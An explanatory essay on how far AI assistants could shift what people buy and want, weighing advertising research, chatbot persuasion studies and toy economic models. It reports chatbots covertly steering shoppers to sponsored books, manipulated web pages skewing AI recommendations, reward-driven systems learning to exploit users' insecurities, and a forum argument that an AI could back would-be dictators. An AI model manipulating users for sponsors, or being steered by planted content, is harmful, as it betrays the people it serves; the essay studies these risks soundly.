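Some rivals would remain, since sellers can try to influence the assistant itself. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which manipulated web pages made a camera 2.5 times as likely to appear among Bing's recommendations. In another experiment, AI shopping agents penalized products labeled "Sponsored" but favored those with a platform's endorsement. An assistant that gives less weight to advertising could protect its users from sellers, but its developer could still steer those users.

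People may also become more resistant to persuasion. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections by the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, cites a finding that advertising elasticities have fallen over the decades. A newer analysis by Korkames and colleagues found no such decline, so it is unclear whether people have become harder to influence. Evidence that people resist persuasion by AI is also weak so far. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research has not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

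The book experiment suggests why resistance may come slowly. Only 22% of shoppers with the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but 80% of the books those shoppers named really were sponsored. People seem to lack suspicion more than the ability to identify bias. A few public scandals could make them more suspicious, but that may not be enough, because more than half of the shoppers who received a warning still chose a sponsored book.

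### Steady spending can hide changed wants

Income and working hours set the firmest limit on total consumption. A household cannot spend much more than it earns for long, however persuasive its AI assistant is. People can stretch this limit by borrowing, saving less or working more, but AI could not double total consumption just by making people want twice as much.

But this is a limit on spending, and wants can change a great deal within it. Suppose a household's wants follow the formula

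utility = a·ln(restaurant meals) + b·ln(other goods) + c·ln(free time)

Its employer fixes its hours and it spends its whole income of $3,000 a month. It then spends a/(a + b) of its income on restaurant meals. If a is 1 and b is 9, that is $300. Now let an assistant change these numbers in two ways:

- If a rises to 5 and b falls to 5, the household spends $1,500 on restaurant meals. Its priorities have changed greatly, but total consumption is still $3,000.
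- If a and b both double, the household wants goods twice as much relative to free time, but it still spends $300 on restaurant meals and $3,000 in total. No purchase changes at all.

The second change would become visible only if the household could choose its hours. With c at 20, it would then go from working a third of its time to half. While hours are fixed, the extra desire doesn't show up in the spending data and might appear only as frustration.

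Stable total consumption therefore does not show that wants are stable. East Germany may be a case where wants differed but total spending did not. In the 1990 survey, people around Dresden, who had lacked Western television, seemed less eager for possessions than other East Germans. Three years later, access to Western television made no detectable difference to total spending. The survey evidence is fragile, but it is compatible with the spending result.

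Many important wants hardly involve spending. Someone might come to prefer a chatbot's company to that of friends, lose interest in having children, or care less about honesty, and still spend the same amount each month. Even a perfect study of advertising and total consumption would put no upper limit on how far AI could change such wants.

### What an assistant can do that an advertisement can't

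Advertising has had little effect on broader wants partly because advertisers have seldom paid to change them, since most gain more by winning buyers from rivals. AI could make such attempts more attractive. Qiu and Mei suggest that industry associations and dominant companies might pay for an assistant to frame its answers to favor a whole type of product. A maker of exercise machines could pay for advice that everyone should own a treadmill, or a supplement company for answers that blame tiredness on a lack of vitamins instead of a lack of sleep. Qiu and Mei know of no established way to price such framing, and major companies' public descriptions of their advertising don't include it.

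Commercials and AI conversations also differ in format. A commercial lasts about 30 seconds and is the same for everyone. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion studies lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the AI could respond to each objection. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* found that interactive formats were more persuasive than single messages when other factors were held constant, although it had few studies to compare. Argyle and colleagues' experiments found no clear benefit from interaction. Replying may therefore make AI more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. An assistant's ability to hold people's attention may matter more.

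An assistant may also carry out the purchase. Salvi and colleagues cite figures showing that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025. Qiu and Mei note that when an assistant books a trip through Expedia, the user may never see what Booking.com offered, whereas a search engine that demotes a rival still leaves it on the page. If someone lets an assistant choose their detergent, a deal with one manufacturer could move all their detergent purchases to a new brand without any persuasion.

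This kind of control changes what people buy without changing what they want, at least at first. Over time, using a product can create a taste for it. Migrants keep buying the brands of their old region for decades, and a person whose assistant has ordered the same coffee for ten years may come to prefer it.

Small influences can also add up through habits and friends. Suppose an assistant's advice adds one cup of coffee a week to what each user drinks. Half of any increase carries over to the next week as habit, and each person drinks an extra 0.3 cups for every extra cup their friends drink. If the advice continues, the increase settles at

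1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.3) = 5 cups a week

Without the influence of friends, it would settle at two. A trial that gave the assistant to only one person in each group of friends would therefore miss more than half of the effect. These numbers are invented. Friends also multiply the effect of television commercials, so comparisons between whole regions already include some of that influence. An assistant would differ from commercials mainly if it pushed people in one direction for years, since commercials for different products pull them in many directions.

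However, a weak message does not always become a strong one through repetition. *Don't Panic Yet* describes a trial in which 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, about three a day. The effect was minimal, even though the essay describes these voters as persuadable.

### The debate over extreme persuasion

The best evidence against extreme AI persuasion comes from outside the laboratory. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They also argue that people are more stubborn than gullible. In a review covering 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people were good at spotting false news, and they doubted true news more often than they believed false news. The widespread AI manipulation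 predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, which Simon and Altay attribute to old obstacles such as strong party loyalties and the difficulty of getting anyone's attention.

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, adds that researchers paid the participants in a leading study to talk to the chatbots. Outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot or discount what it tells them, as they already do with politicians they dislike. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* likewise explains that political chatbots have limited impact because it is hard to get people to engage with them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They note that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more.

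A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution should already have made humans very good at persuasion, because it has long helped people to have children. Mathematics had no such importance, so AI should surpass people at mathematics long before it does at persuasion. The commenter adds that AI would learn persuasion slowly, because it takes a long time to find out whether an attempt worked.

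Recent results have weakened this argument for text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 275 people as persuaders in their first two studies, including winners of a tournament with 1,154 contestants. The best of them had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them raised the debaters' average by only one point, which could easily be chance. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for groups of human persuaders. The 2025 meta-analysis found no consistent difference between AI and humans, but it covered older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

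People who expect stronger persuasion from AI put more weight on relationships than on arguments. *Artificial Influence (2023)* points to Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers optimized it for long conversations. Its sessions averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine in text conversations between people. The paper notes that a virtual partner can recommend a restaurant to each user who asks what to have for dinner, while a celebrity can't film a separate commercial for every fan. Companions would then become an advertising channel that people seek out and trust.

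In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, Barcay (2025) argues that a system rewarded for advertising revenue could learn to "inflame human desires" by using the insecurities people reveal when they ask for help, even if no engineer chose this tactic. Barcay heads the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. Simulations support the idea that software can learn to influence its users for reward, but they were built on assumptions about how real people's tastes respond.

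*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a powerful AI would not need to persuade everyone. Dictators have taken over countries by recruiting followers in a crisis, and an AI could back many would-be dictators at once and keep supporting those who made progress. The post also cites people with "AI psychosis", who have wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence, as evidence that some people are already highly susceptible. It reports a friend's reply that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back.

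The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a chatbot profoundly changed one user in 10,000, an experiment measuring average opinion would not detect it, but among a billion users it would happen to 100,000 people. That is a serious danger, and it may be enough for someone seeking power, but the effect on what the general public wants could still be small. Many of the people affected may also have been unwell beforehand, so their cases don't show what would happen to everyone else.

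Another commenter on the post argues that many cult leaders try to change what their followers value, and that Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words. Changing someone's values is a different skill from winning an argument about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues' results show that AI is better than expert humans at changing opinions in text, but not that it can change what people value.

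The disagreement depends heavily on trust. Simon and Altay say that repeating a claim stops working when people distrust its source, but that people readily accept surprising facts, such as the movement of continents, when sources they trust agree. Unwanted political messages rarely meet that condition. An assistant that has given someone good advice for years might, and it would not have to compete for attention, because the user comes to it. So the strongest evidence that people are hard to persuade comes from a setting quite unlike the trusted assistant that worries the other side.

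### Estimates for three uses of AI

The estimates below combine the calculations with judgment. They describe what AI could do if the company behind it, or an advertiser, consistently tried to move people in one direction.

| Use of AI | Effect on purchases | Lasting effect on wants | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | About 2% more demand for an established kind of product, at most about 12%; total consumption up by 0 to 2% | Small for most people | Fairly high |
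| Daily adviser | Shifts of 20 to 40 percentage points in which option people choose; 10 to 30% more demand for a favored kind of product | Possibly substantial after years of use | Moderate for choices, low for wants |
| Companion from childhood | No useful estimate | Anywhere from slight to as strong as a close relative's | Very low |

The first estimate deserves the most confidence because it covers the use of AI most similar to existing advertising. Advertisements that AI writes, targets or personalizes still compete with other advertisements for a few seconds of attention, and so far they have not clearly outperformed others in field tests. The lower end of the range is more likely, since the corrected elasticities are closer to 0.02 than to 0.12. Advertising's effect could exceed the range for new or addictive products, as it may have for cigarettes when television arrived.

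For a daily adviser, the figure for choices comes mainly from the book experiment, where the chatbot raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 18 to 39 points. Choices with higher stakes would probably move less, and purchases that people delegate entirely could move more. The figure for a kind of product is much less certain, because it assumes that steady advice from a trusted source could match the largest effects in the advertising record, such as television's effect on smoking. One result counts against that assumption. Shoppers who used a chatbot were no more likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that they would be. They enjoyed the experience more, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

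Even less is known about an adviser's effect on lasting wants. Most of a single conversation's effect on opinions disappears within ten months, but someone who uses an adviser daily has many conversations with it. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

Advertising has no close parallel to an AI companion that someone has from childhood. The nearest evidence is about food. People who grew up with a diet may keep it for decades, even when they are short of calories and it gives them fewer. They acquired that taste over thousands of meals with their families. An AI companion could influence a child as often, with affection and approval, before the child has settled tastes. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests for this reason that children would be easier to influence than adults. But most children would still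 have parents, teachers and friends, whose influence might keep the companion's small. Parents differ from one another, though, while a single company could give millions of companions the same leanings, much as one Brazilian television network showed small families to a whole country.
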